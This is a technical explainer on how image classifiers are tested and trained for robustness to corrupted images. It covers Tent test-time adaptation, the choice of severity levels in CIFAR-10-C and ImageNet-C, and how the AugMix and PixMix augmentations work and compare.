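Noise or fog changes the typical values of $z$, so the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from clean training images no longer fit. In a network with *batch normalization*, Tent recomputes both from the current batch of test images. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network's predictions more confident, and leaves all the other weights alone. The measure of confidence is entropy:

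$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the network gives class $k$. With ten classes, a network that gives each class 10% has an entropy of 2.30. If it gives one class 90% and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.54.

For each batch, Tent computes the average entropy of the network's predictions and moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one small step in the direction that lowers it. The new values apply from the next batch onwards. Fan and colleagues count only about 40,000 of these values in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. But computing the step takes time, and in their tests Tent took 2.26 times as long as the same model without adaptation.

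Entropy can stand in for the missing labels because confident predictions tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's entropy and its accuracy. Lowering entropy does not always raise accuracy, however, because a network can also become more confident in a wrong answer. It then carries the altered settings into the next batch.

The survey's CIFAR-10-C results let us separate the two parts of the method. The table gives error at severity 5 for a Wide ResNet. The middle column is for a method that recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but leaves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ unchanged.

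| Corruption | No adaptation | New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Impulse noise | 72.9% | 36.3% | 28.6% |
| Defocus blur | 46.9% | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| Fog | 26.0% | 15.3% | 18.6% |
| Brightness | 9.3% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Contrast | 46.7% | 12.6% | 20.3% |
| JPEG | 30.3% | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Mean of all fifteen | 43.5% | 20.4% | 20.7% |

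The whole average gain here comes from recomputing the statistics. The entropy step helped on five corruptions (the three noises, glass blur and JPEG) and hurt on the other ten. It did better on ImageNet-C, but most of the gain there still came from the new statistics, which lowered ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 65.2%. Tent, which adds the entropy step, lowered it to 62.5%.

Brightness is the one corruption that the unadapted network handles well even at severity 5, and Tent made the network's performance on it worse. Lower severities contain many more cases in which the unadapted network does well, and a test at severity 5 cannot show whether Tent would do harm there too.

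The survey also concludes that methods built around batch normalization fail on transformers, which usually have a different kind of normalization layer, and it calls this a structural result that holds on any benchmark. This claim is too strong in the case of Tent. Tent lowered the score of a transformer that labels the parts of street scenes, but when Fan and colleagues applied it to a transformer that classifies images, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.5% to 63.2%.

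### Why these scores need their own comparison

Unlike a fixed classifier, an adapted classifier can give an image a different answer depending on which other images are in the test. Its score therefore depends on the model, the adaptation method and several details of the stream of test images.

The benefit of test-time adaptation can depend on how many images arrive at once. The survey advises batches of at least 64 for methods that recompute normalization statistics, and the standard protocol uses 200. Zeng and colleagues also adapted the image-text model CLIP to one image at a time, resetting it after each. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was then 24.53% with Tent and 24.54% without it. A photo app that receives single pictures from many users is closer to this case than to a batch of 200 images with the same corruption.

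The usual test also applies one corruption at a time, at constant strength, with the classes well mixed. This gives the adaptation method information that a fixed model never receives, because each image in a batch is evidence of how the others were corrupted. The comparison is still useful to someone who expects images like these, such as the operator of a camera with a dirty lens, but it does not show that the adapted model has learned more robust features than a fixed one.

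Averaging over corruptions can also hide large failures. When Zeng and colleagues ran Tent on CLIP in batches and reset the model before each new corruption, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 61.2% to 61.9%, but accuracy fell from 37.9% to 15.4% on Gaussian noise and rose from 62.4% to 80.7% on contrast. Tent helped the Wide ResNet on Gaussian noise but hurt CLIP, so a gain on one model is weak evidence about another.

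The fair baseline for an adapted model is the same model without adaptation, in the same test. Published baselines are not always interchangeable. Zeng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested CLIP with the same image encoder on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and without adaptation it averaged 24.5% and 25.5%, respectively. This 1-point difference is larger than the 0.6 points that Tent gained in Zeng and colleagues' test.

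Comparing an adapted model with an augmentation method is even harder. Erichson and colleagues report an error of 8.2% on CIFAR-10-C for a Wide ResNet trained with NoisyMix, averaged over five severities, with the model fixed during the test. The survey's figure of 20.7% for Tent is for severity 5, with a model that had ordinary training and was adapted during the test. A direct comparison would need results for both models at every severity, and ideally for the NoisyMix model with adaptation too, since the two methods can be combined.

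Adaptation gains on corruptions may also be a poor guide to gains on other kinds of shift. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, DeYO was the best method for corruptions, raising CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 35.0%. On four test sets with other shifts, such as sketches and newly collected photographs, it raised the average only from 57.2% to 57.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that corruptions disturb low-level image statistics, which normalization layers are well suited to correct.

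### What happens when the corruption changes

Some researchers reset the model before each corruption. Others run it through all fifteen in a fixed order without a reset, as was done for the survey's table, and others mix the corruptions within each batch. The results can differ a good deal, even though all are labeled "ImageNet-C, severity 5".

Without resets, mistakes can build up. The survey reports that Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds through the corruptions, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network. Huang and colleagues saw a faster collapse with a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompt. Without resets, it performed well on the first block of 500 images, fell below 10% accuracy within four blocks, and ended near 3%.

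Press, Schneider and colleagues (*RDumb*, 2023) built a benchmark for this problem, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). It is a long stream in which the corruption keeps changing, so it measures a method's eventual accuracy as well as how quickly accuracy rises at first. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than a model that did not adapt. A single pass through the fifteen corruptions is evidently too short to reveal this. Their remedy, also called RDumb, returns the model to its original state at regular intervals, and it matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

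Mixing the corruptions causes a different difficulty, because a single set of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ has to be a compromise between them. Fan and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model to each ImageNet-C corruption separately, then compared the directions in which its parameters moved. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average was 0.69, and one corruption scored close to 0 against some of the others. They cite a strong earlier method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when corruptions arrived mixed instead of one at a time.

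Tent can still improve accuracy on a mixed stream, as it did when it raised the transformer's accuracy from 55.5% to 63.2%. When Fan and colleagues added drawings, artworks, unusually hard photographs and undamaged ImageNet images to the mixture, Tent raised accuracy from 55.9% to 62.3%.

Even these streams keep every corrupted image at severity 5. The survey lists this as one way the standard protocol differs from real use, along with the fixed order and the closed list of fifteen corruptions. Outdoors, fog thickens and clears, and much of the time a camera's images have little or no corruption. A method that adapts well to constant thick fog might adapt badly when the fog clears.

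### The case for severity 5

The best argument for reporting error at severity 5 is that it leaves room for improvement. Two good methods may be easier to tell apart there than at severity 1, where both are close to their clean accuracy.

Testing only at severity 5 also takes a fifth of the computation, because on ImageNet-C it needs 750,000 images instead of 3.75 million. This matters for slow adaptation methods. Huang and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per image for one prompt-tuning method. At that speed, testing on one graphics card takes about three days for severity 5 and fifteen for all five severities. Another method, which generates extra versions of each image with a diffusion model, took 21 seconds per image, so it would need six months for severity 5 and two and a half years for the full set.

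Testing a fixed classifier only at severity 5 saves less than an hour, because all of ImageNet-C takes about an hour at 1,000 images per second. Even for slow methods, it is better to test all five severities on a random fifth of the images, which takes the same amount of compute as testing severity 5 on all of them. This leaves 10,000 images for each corruption and severity, so the standard error of each error rate is at most half a percentage point.

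A third argument is that failures do the most damage in harsh conditions. An engineer who already knows that a system copes with light snow may care only about heavy snow. Severity 5 may then be the right test, but only for the corruptions the system will meet, and only if the constants in the code produce corruption similar to what it will face. The label "severity 5" is not enough to establish that similarity, because its settings differ between the two datasets.

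### How much of the image is left

The main argument against severity 5 is that some images may no longer contain enough information to be classified. *SwordBench*, a benchmark for methods that edit a vision model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C on the grounds that the damage often obscures the object, "rendering classification impractical".

*SwordBench* supports this claim with sample images, not with a test of what people can recognize. The claim is too strong as a general statement. The transformer in Fan and colleagues' tests classified 55.5% of severity 5 images correctly without any adaptation, whereas random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so most of these images evidently still contain usable information about the object. The concern remains reasonable for individual images and for the hardest corruptions. If an image no longer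 contains that information, a better model can improve only by guessing better, for instance by learning which classes tend to appear against a green background.

Human accuracy would help to settle how much of the error is avoidable. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) describes experiments with 7,718 people and 14 common corruptions, over a range from the original image to complete loss of visible content. The gap between people and networks turned out to be larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested. This is evidence that networks fail on many images that people can still recognize. But the strength of corruption in that study follows a continuous scale of visible change, so its results do not translate directly into human accuracy at ImageNet-C's severities 1 to 5. (LAION-C has human results of its own.)

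Human accuracy would not be a strict upper limit either, since Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on a distortion can beat people on it. If people scored 40% on the strongest Gaussian noise, a model that scored 50% would not be suspicious for that reason alone. The human figure would mainly help readers judge whether a 60% error rate is a defect that users would notice or the result of almost unreadable images.

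The uneven scales make the average at severity 5 even harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' unadapted CLIP scored 66.7% on clean ImageNet. At severity 5, its accuracy fell 11 points to 55.6% with the brightness corruption and 53 points to 13.3% with Gaussian noise. Averaging over all five severities does not remove this unevenness, but reporting each corruption's result at every severity at least lets a reader compare corruptions at levels that are about equally hard for the model.

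### Two models with the same gain at severity 5

The most practical objection is that reporting only severity 5 can hide worse performance at the milder levels. The invented error rates below, averaged over corruptions, illustrate this for a baseline and two new models.

| Severity | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 22% | 16% | 22% |
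| 4 | 32% | 22% | 27% |
| 5 | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 24.8% | 17.8% | 22.2% |

A paper that reported error only at severity 5 would show a gain of 15 points for both models. Across the five severities, the mean gain is 7.0 points for model A and 2.6 for model B. Model A is better than the baseline at every severity, while model B is worse at 1 and 2, no better at 3, and better only at 4 and 5.

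Model B could still be a better choice than the baseline for some systems. Suppose every image a system receives is damaged at either severity 1 or 5. Model B makes 4 more errors per hundred images than the baseline at severity 1 and 15 fewer at severity 5, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than 4/19 of the images, about 21%, are at severity 5. Model A beats both at any share below 100%, and at 100% it ties with model B.

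Averaging over severities would also have hidden the problem. Model B's mean improves by 2.6 points because the large gain at severity 5 outweighs the losses at severities 1 and 2. Errors are usually larger at high severities and so can fall further, which means the top levels tend to dominate even an equally weighted average. For example, severities 4 and 5 account for 25 of the 35 points that model A gains in total over the five levels.

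The curve also gives a more intuitive way to express a gain, by asking how much milder the corruption would have to be for the baseline to do as well. Model A's error at severity 5 is 30%. The baseline's error is 22% at severity 3 and 32% at severity 4, so on a straight line between them it reaches 30% at

$$3 + \frac{30-22}{32-22} = 3.8$$

Models A and B have the same error at severity 5, which is about the error the baseline has at severity 3.8. But model B does worse than the baseline at severity 1, where its error is 14%. The baseline doesn't reach that error until severity 1.8.

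The value 3.8 is only a rough guide. Severities are labels for hand-picked settings, and the step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3. Some ImageNet-C corruptions, such as the elastic transformation, also change in character between levels, so an intermediate severity may not correspond to any real image. The calculation is most reliable for a single corruption with one main setting, such as Gaussian noise, where one can interpolate the standard deviation.

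### What to report

The most useful single addition to a severity 5 score is the whole severity curve, which takes only six numbers per model: clean error and the average error at each of the five levels. Clean error matters because undamaged images are often the most common kind in use, so a method that trades clean accuracy for robustness may do more harm than good. Model B's losses at severities 1 and 2 are reason to suspect a loss on clean images too.

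Researchers should report results for each corruption alongside the curve. The full table has 75 error rates and fits in an appendix or a data file. Readers can use it to apply their own weights, check for a collapse like CLIP's on Gaussian noise, and compute mCE or any other average. For an adapted model, researchers should also state the batch size, the order of the images and corruptions, and when they reset the model. They should include the unadapted model's results from the same run of the code.

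The remaining item is variation between training runs. Two networks with the same design and training method will differ a little, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Robustness can vary more than clean accuracy does. Erichson and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 models five times and printed the mean, minimum and maximum accuracy. These are some of their results for ResNet-18, averaged over all severities:

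| Training method | Clean accuracy, mean (range) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% (95.2–95.4) | 73.8% (73.5–74.2) |
| CutMix | 96.5% (96.4–96.6) | 73.0% (71.8–73.9) |
| NoisyMix | 95.3% (95.2–95.3) | 91.2% (91.1–91.3) |

CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, varied by 0.2 points between runs on clean images and 2.1 on corrupted ones. Its best run beat the worst run with ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C, although its mean was lower, so someone who trained each model once could have found either one more robust. NoisyMix beat both by far too much for this variation to change its ranking.

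A score should be reported with its own range. Erichson and colleagues' ranges are for averages over five severities, so they do not show how much accuracy at severity 5 alone would vary. For adapted models, a range may also leave out variation from training, because repeated tests may start from the same trained network. Fan and colleagues repeated their adaptation experiments with three random seeds on ready-made models, and Tent's accuracy on the transformer varied by only about 0.1 points. That figure shows how repeatable the adaptation is, but does not include the variation from training the network again.

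## How AugMix and PixMix train for corruptions they have not seen

AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several randomly altered copies of a training image and trains the network to give the same answer for the blend as for the original. PixMix (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training images with unrelated pictures, mostly fractals. Neither method trains on noise, blur or weather effects, yet each cut a Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C by more than half.

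### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of image alterations that gives the best accuracy. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image), because these might overlap with the test corruptions. They also left out all noise and blur. Nine operations remain. Five change the geometry: rotation, and a shift or a slant in either direction. The other four change the colours:

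- *Autocontrast* stretches the colours to fill the available range.
- *Equalize* spreads the brightness values more evenly over the range.
- *Posterize* reduces the number of colour levels.
- *Solarize* inverts the brightest pixels.

The training augmentations are not completely separate from the test corruptions. Autocontrast and equalize change contrast, although they usually raise it, while the contrast corruption in the test set lowers it.

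AugMix makes each new image in three steps:

1. It builds three chains. For each chain, it picks one, two or three operations at random and applies them in turn to the original image, at random strengths.
2. It draws three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the three results, pixel by pixel.
3. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends that average with the original:

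$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The three weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ from a Beta distribution, both with their parameters set to 1. This makes every set of weights that adds up to 1 equally likely. Every value of $m$ is also equally likely, so the original image makes up half of the blend on average.

Suppose a pixel in a photo of a dog has the value 204 on the 0–255 scale. The first chain rotates and then slants the picture, which moves a darker part of the dog, with a value of 120, to that spot. The second chain only posterizes, which lowers 204 to 192. The third only solarizes, which turns 204 into 255 − 204 = 51. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of the three values is 127.8. If $m$ is 0.4, the new value is 0.4 × 204 + 0.6 × 127.8, or about 158. The whole picture looks like a multiple exposure made from 40%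 original, 30% rotated and slanted copy, 18% posterized copy and 12% solarized copy.

Averaging several short chains of operations produces varied images while preserving most of their content. A single long chain would also produce variety, but Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues argue that it quickly degrades the images.

### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two blends of each training image, with fresh random choices for each. The network then predicts class probabilities for the original ($p_0$) and for the two blends ($p_1$ and $p_2$). Training minimizes

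$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. It covers only the original image. The blends enter through the second term, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the three predictions differ:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

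$M$ is the average prediction, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/M_k)$, summed over the classes $k$, measures how far a prediction $p$ is from $M$. The weight of the penalty is $\lambda$, which *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) gives as 12 for AugMix.

For example, suppose the only classes are dog and cat, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the original, 80% for one blend and 40% for the other. The average is 70%, and the divergence is 0.11. Multiplied by 12, it gives a penalty of about 1.3, while the classification loss for the original is only 0.1. Training therefore mainly pushes the network to make its prediction for the second blend match the other two. The penalty would be zero if all three predictions were the same, even if they were wrong, so the classification loss is still necessary.

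The divergence also has an upper limit, which stops one badly distorted blend from dominating the training. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues give the limit as the logarithm of the number of classes, but with three predictions it also cannot exceed $\log 3$, about 1.1, however many classes there are. They found that comparing the original with only one blend worked less well, and that adding a third blend helped little.

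The consistency loss slows training because the network has to process three images instead of one. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* found that NoisyMix, which uses the same loss, took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training. *PRIME* (2021), which introduced a rival augmentation method, reports only 1.2 times the ordinary training time for AugMix, but that figure probably leaves out the consistency loss. The released AugMix code has an option to turn the loss off, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues say gives "slightly lower performance".

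### AugMix's results

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested four network designs on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a similar dataset with 100 classes. These are the average corruption errors:

| Network | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training | CIFAR-10-C, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, ordinary training | CIFAR-100-C, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.8% | 15.0% | 56.4% | 42.7% |
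| DenseNet | 30.7% | 12.7% | 59.3% | 39.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 26.9% | 11.2% | 53.3% | 35.9% |
| ResNeXt | 27.5% | 10.9% | 53.4% | 34.9% |

The gain is large for every network design, and clean error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, averaging 5.4% with ordinary training and 5.1% with AugMix. The averages in the paper's introduction differ slightly from those in its table, so quoting the result for a particular network is safer.

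On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Corruption error fell for all fifteen corruptions, most for contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66), and least for brightness (from 65 to 58). Adding training images in the style of paintings lowered mCE further, to 64.9, but raised clean error to 25.2%.

The trained AugMix ResNet-50 available for download differs slightly from the model in the paper. The project's instructions list its mCE as 65.3, which is 3.1 points better than the published 68.4. A new method that beats the published result might therefore still be worse than the downloadable model.

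AugMix also improved *calibration*, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when it gives answers with 70% confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over the four designs.

### What each part of AugMix adds

An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues ran one with the Wide ResNet:

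| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains, no consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random operations alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points by which AugMix lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing lowers it by another 3.9 points without the consistency loss and 3.5 with it. The consistency loss lowers it by 2.3 points without mixing and 1.9 with it. On CIFAR-100-C, mixing also helps more than the loss does, and each helps with or without the other. The table gives only one figure for each setting, so the differences of about 2 points are somewhat uncertain. Erichson and colleagues saw CutMix's results vary by that much between training runs.

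On ImageNet-C, by contrast, random operations without mixing or the consistency loss lowered mCE only from 80.6 to 76.1, a little over a third of AugMix's gain. Mixing and the loss together accounted for the rest, but the paper does not report their separate effects there.

Later results on the consistency loss are mixed. *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) proves that, for linear regression, a consistency penalty uses augmented data more efficiently than training on it as extra examples, and reports CIFAR-100 experiments consistent with this. But in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation*, adding the Jensen-Shannon loss to a strong set of augmentations changed accuracy by +0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, −0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and −2.9 on a corrupted version of TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet.

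*Puzzle Mix* (2020) describes a substitute that needs less computation. It combines two AugMix images, choosing regions that matter for recognizing the objects, and drops the consistency loss. Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 2.3 points lower than with standard AugMix. The consistency loss is therefore useful in AugMix, but a method can perform well without it.

More mixing can reduce robustness. When Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggest that some of the blends may have resembled a different class.

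### Variety, or resemblance to the test

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues attribute AugMix's success mainly to variety. They argue that a network can memorize a fixed set of distortions but not an endless supply of random ones. Their CIFAR-10-C results support this. Random chains gave the Wide ResNet an error of 17.0%, compared with 23.9% for AutoAugment with the overlapping operations removed. AutoAugment's combinations come from a search for accuracy and are less varied. On ImageNet-C, however, AutoAugment did better, with an mCE of 72.7 against 76.1 for random operations, so variety from random operations is evidently not the whole explanation.

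Another possibility is that mixing produces images that look like the test corruptions. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that mixing reduced the measured distance between augmented and corrupted images. Averaging an image with slightly shifted copies gives a crude motion blur, and averaging it with a solarized copy darkens the bright areas, which can lower the contrast. AugMix improved most on motion blur and contrast in ImageNet-C.

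PRIME, which draws on a wider range of random transformations than AugMix, offers further support. Its images were twice as close to the test corruptions as AugMix's, and it beat AugMix by 1.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 3.3 on CIFAR-100-C. The two methods differ in other ways, so this is only a correlation. But if resemblance explains much of the gain, AugMix should help less with corruptions that its blends do not resemble.

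Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also tested which patterns cause a network to make errors by adding waves of different frequencies to clean CIFAR-10 images. High frequencies are fine patterns, such as the grain in a noisy photo, and low frequencies are broad changes in brightness. An ordinary network handled low frequencies well but misclassified more than 80% of images with some high-frequency patterns. AugMix made the network much less sensitive to medium and high frequencies without making it worse on low ones. This result is compatible with either explanation.

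### How PixMix blends in fractals

PixMix uses a collection of 18,930 pictures called the mixing set. Of these, 14,230 are fractals, patterns with similar detail at many scales, which Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues downloaded from curated collections on the art website DeviantArt. The other 4,700 are *feature visualizations*, images that researchers generate to find out what a network, or part of one, responds to (*Feature Visualization*, 2017). The ones in PixMix come from the early layers of several image networks.

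PixMix makes a new training image as follows:

1. It starts with the original image and, half the time, applies one ordinary operation such as rotation or posterizing.
2. It chooses a number of mixing rounds from 0 to 4, all equally likely.
3. In each round, it picks either a freshly altered copy of the original or a picture from the mixing set, with equal probability, and blends it in by addition or multiplication.

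PixMix keeps the original image's label after mixing in a fractal, because the fractal does not belong to any of the classes. It uses no consistency loss, so the network processes only one version of each training image at a time.

The exact arithmetic appears in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, an adaptation of the original code. Let $x$ be a pixel of the current image and $z$ the same pixel of the picture to blend in, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two ways of blending are

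$$\text{additive:}\quad 2x'-1 = a(2x-1) + b(2z-1)$$

$$\text{multiplicative:}\quad 2x' = (2x)^a\,(2z)^b$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ are random and need not add up to 1. With the CIFAR settings, $a$ averages 0.75 and $b$ averages 0.25 in half of the draws. In the other half, $a$ averages 1.25 and $b$ averages −0.25, which partly subtracts the second picture and exaggerates the current image. After the last round, the program sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

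The pixel value of 204 from the earlier example is 0.8 on this scale. Suppose PixMix applies two rounds of mixing. The first adds a fractal whose value at that pixel is 0.3, with $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.25$, which gives 0.675. The second multiplies in a solarized copy of the original, whose value there is 0.2, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, which gives about 0.53, or 135 on the 0–255 scale.

About 39% of PixMix's training images contain no fractal or feature visualization, averaged over the possible numbers of mixing rounds. PixMix sometimes uses zero rounds, and each round has an even chance of mixing in a copy of the original image instead of a picture from the mixing set.

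PixMix was less strict than AugMix about keeping the test corruptions out of training. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues describe their augmentations as non-overlapping, but the training commands they published switch on the full list of thirteen operations, which includes contrast and brightness according to PyTorch-OOD. The AugMix function in torchvision, a widely used image library, has the same option on by default, so reproducing the version in the AugMix paper requires setting `all_ops` to `False`.

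### PixMix's results

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on each CIFAR dataset and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for PixMix:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 4.4% → 4.2% | 21.3% → 20.3% | 23.9% → 22.6% |
| Average corruption error | 26.4% → 9.5% | 50.0% → 30.5% | – |
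| mCE | – | – | 78.2 → 65.8 |
| Calibration error on corrupted images | 22.7% → 3.7% | 31.2% → 8.1% | 12.0% → 6.3% |
| Anomaly detection (higher is better) | 91.9% → 97.0% | 77.7% → 89.3% | 79.7% → 85.7% |

The networks and training schedules differ from those in the AugMix paper, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10-C errors have since fallen. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation* reports 6.5% error for a Wide ResNet trained partly on computer-generated images.

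Anomaly detection means recognizing that an image belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. The score is the probability that the network rates a random image from outside those classes as more anomalous than a random image from within them, so guessing would give 50%. Outlier Exposure scored slightly higher than PixMix on both CIFAR datasets (98.4% and 90.3%), but it needs a large set of example outliers for training.

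On ImageNet-C, PixMix lowered corruption error by an average of 27 points for the three kinds of noise, but by less than 4 for the four kinds of blur. Noise makes up a fifth of the benchmark but accounts for 44% of the total gain. A user whose images suffer mainly from blur should therefore expect much less improvement than the benchmark average.

The overlapping operations explain little of that figure. The contrast score improved by 22 points, but the average gain over the thirteen corruptions other than contrast and brightness is 12.2 points, compared with 12.4 over all fifteen. This calculation cannot rule out that training on contrast changes also helped with related corruptions such as fog.

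### How much the fractals matter

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues credit PixMix's success to *structural complexity*. Random noise is complex in that it takes a long description to reproduce, but it has no organization. Fractals are highly organized, and earlier work had shown they were useful for pretraining image classifiers. To test the idea, the researchers tried other mixing sets on CIFAR-100. They also tried PixMix without a mixing set, and with the mixing set but without altered copies of the original image.

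| What PixMix blends in | CIFAR-100-C error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 50.0% | 21.3% |
| Altered copies only | 34.1% | 19.9% |
| Copies and images of overlapping squares | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Copies and random textures | 36.1% | 20.7% |
| Copies and images from an untrained generator | 37.3% | 20.4% |
| Copies and real photos from the web | 34.5% | 19.6% |
| Copies and black-and-white fractals | 33.9% | 20.3% |
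| Copies and colour fractals | 32.3% | 20.3% |
| Copies and feature visualizations | 30.3% | 21.5% |
| Copies, colour fractals and feature visualizations (PixMix) | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Colour fractals and feature visualizations only | 31.1% | 20.6% |

PixMix lowers corruption error by 19.5 points, and 15.9 of those can be gained using only altered copies of the original image. Removing the mixing set raises the error by only 3.6 points, so Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues overstate its effect on corruption error when they write that removing it "severely harms performance on all safety metrics". The mixing set matters more for calibration, where the error on corrupted images is 15.5% without it and 8.1% with it.

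In the last row, however, the pictures without the altered copies do nearly as well as the full method. The two ingredients can largely replace each other, so it makes little sense to assign a fixed share of the gain to the fractals. The choice of pictures also matters, since four of the mixing sets, including the real photos, gave a higher corruption error than altered copies alone.

The ranking fits the complexity explanation only loosely, because photographs are full of organized structure yet did worse than fractals. The sets also differ in colour, contrast and fine detail, and it is hard to tell which property made the difference without measuring each set's complexity.

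Feature visualizations come from trained networks, so they might pass on some of what those networks learned, an effect known as knowledge distillation. On ImageNet, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tried visualizations from ResNets alone and got an mCE of 64.3, better than the 65.8 of the full mixing set. They conclude that distillation does not explain the results, because those visualizations came from a model with the same design and training data as the one being tested. That argument does not apply to CIFAR, where visualizations from ImageNet networks could bring in information from a much larger dataset.

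*MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence for CIFAR. It applies the PixMix procedure with moiré images, which a short formula generates without a trained network by overlaying up to three patterns of concentric rings. The average corruption error on CIFAR-10-C was 9.4% with moiré images, 9.5% with feature visualizations and 10.8% with fractal art. On CIFAR-100-C, the errors were 30.9%, 30.3% and 33.3%, respectively. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require knowledge from another network. The rings also look much simpler than fractal art, which counts against complexity as the main explanation.

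Their results for individual corruptions on CIFAR-100-C suggest that different pictures help with different kinds of damage:

| Corruption | Fractal art | Feature visualizations | Moiré images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.4% | 31.2% | 38.6% |
| Glass blur | 60.4% | 45.8% | 39.8% |
| Pixelation | 37.7% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| Fog | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| JPEG | 36.7% | 34.4% | 41.5% |

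Changing the mixing pictures lowers error on some corruptions and raises it on others, so the average depends partly on which corruptions the benchmark includes. If the pictures' general complexity were what mattered, we would expect the same mixing set to do best on nearly all corruptions.

The choice of mixing pictures matters less when the rest of the augmentation is stronger. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) extends PixMix with more ways of mixing and with patches that cover only part of the image. Its error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 28.4% and 29.2% across six mixing sets. Even overlapping shapes, which had done poorly in PixMix, gave 29.1%. Removing the ordinary image operations raised the error from 28.6% to 34%. The number of pictures also seems to matter little. *S²-FracMix* (2026), which adds fractals only to the most important parts of an image, reports accuracies of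 90.54% with 100 fractals and 90.56% with 500, and suggests that the fractals serve as "structured noise".

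## Comparing augmentation methods on equal terms

PixMix has an mCE of 65.8 on ImageNet-C and AugMix has 68.4, but the two networks behind these scores had quite different training. The difference says something about the augmentations only if everything else is equal. A fair comparison matches:

- the architecture, since AugMix's error on CIFAR-10-C ran from 10.9% to 15.0% over four network designs
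- the starting weights, which may be random or come from a network that has already learned ImageNet
- the length of training
- the loss, in particular whether it includes a consistency term
- the computation, because AugMix's consistency loss processes three versions of every training image
- the preprocessing of the test images, such as their size and whether they come from the saved files
- the list of permitted operations, since training on contrast changes may help with the contrast corruption

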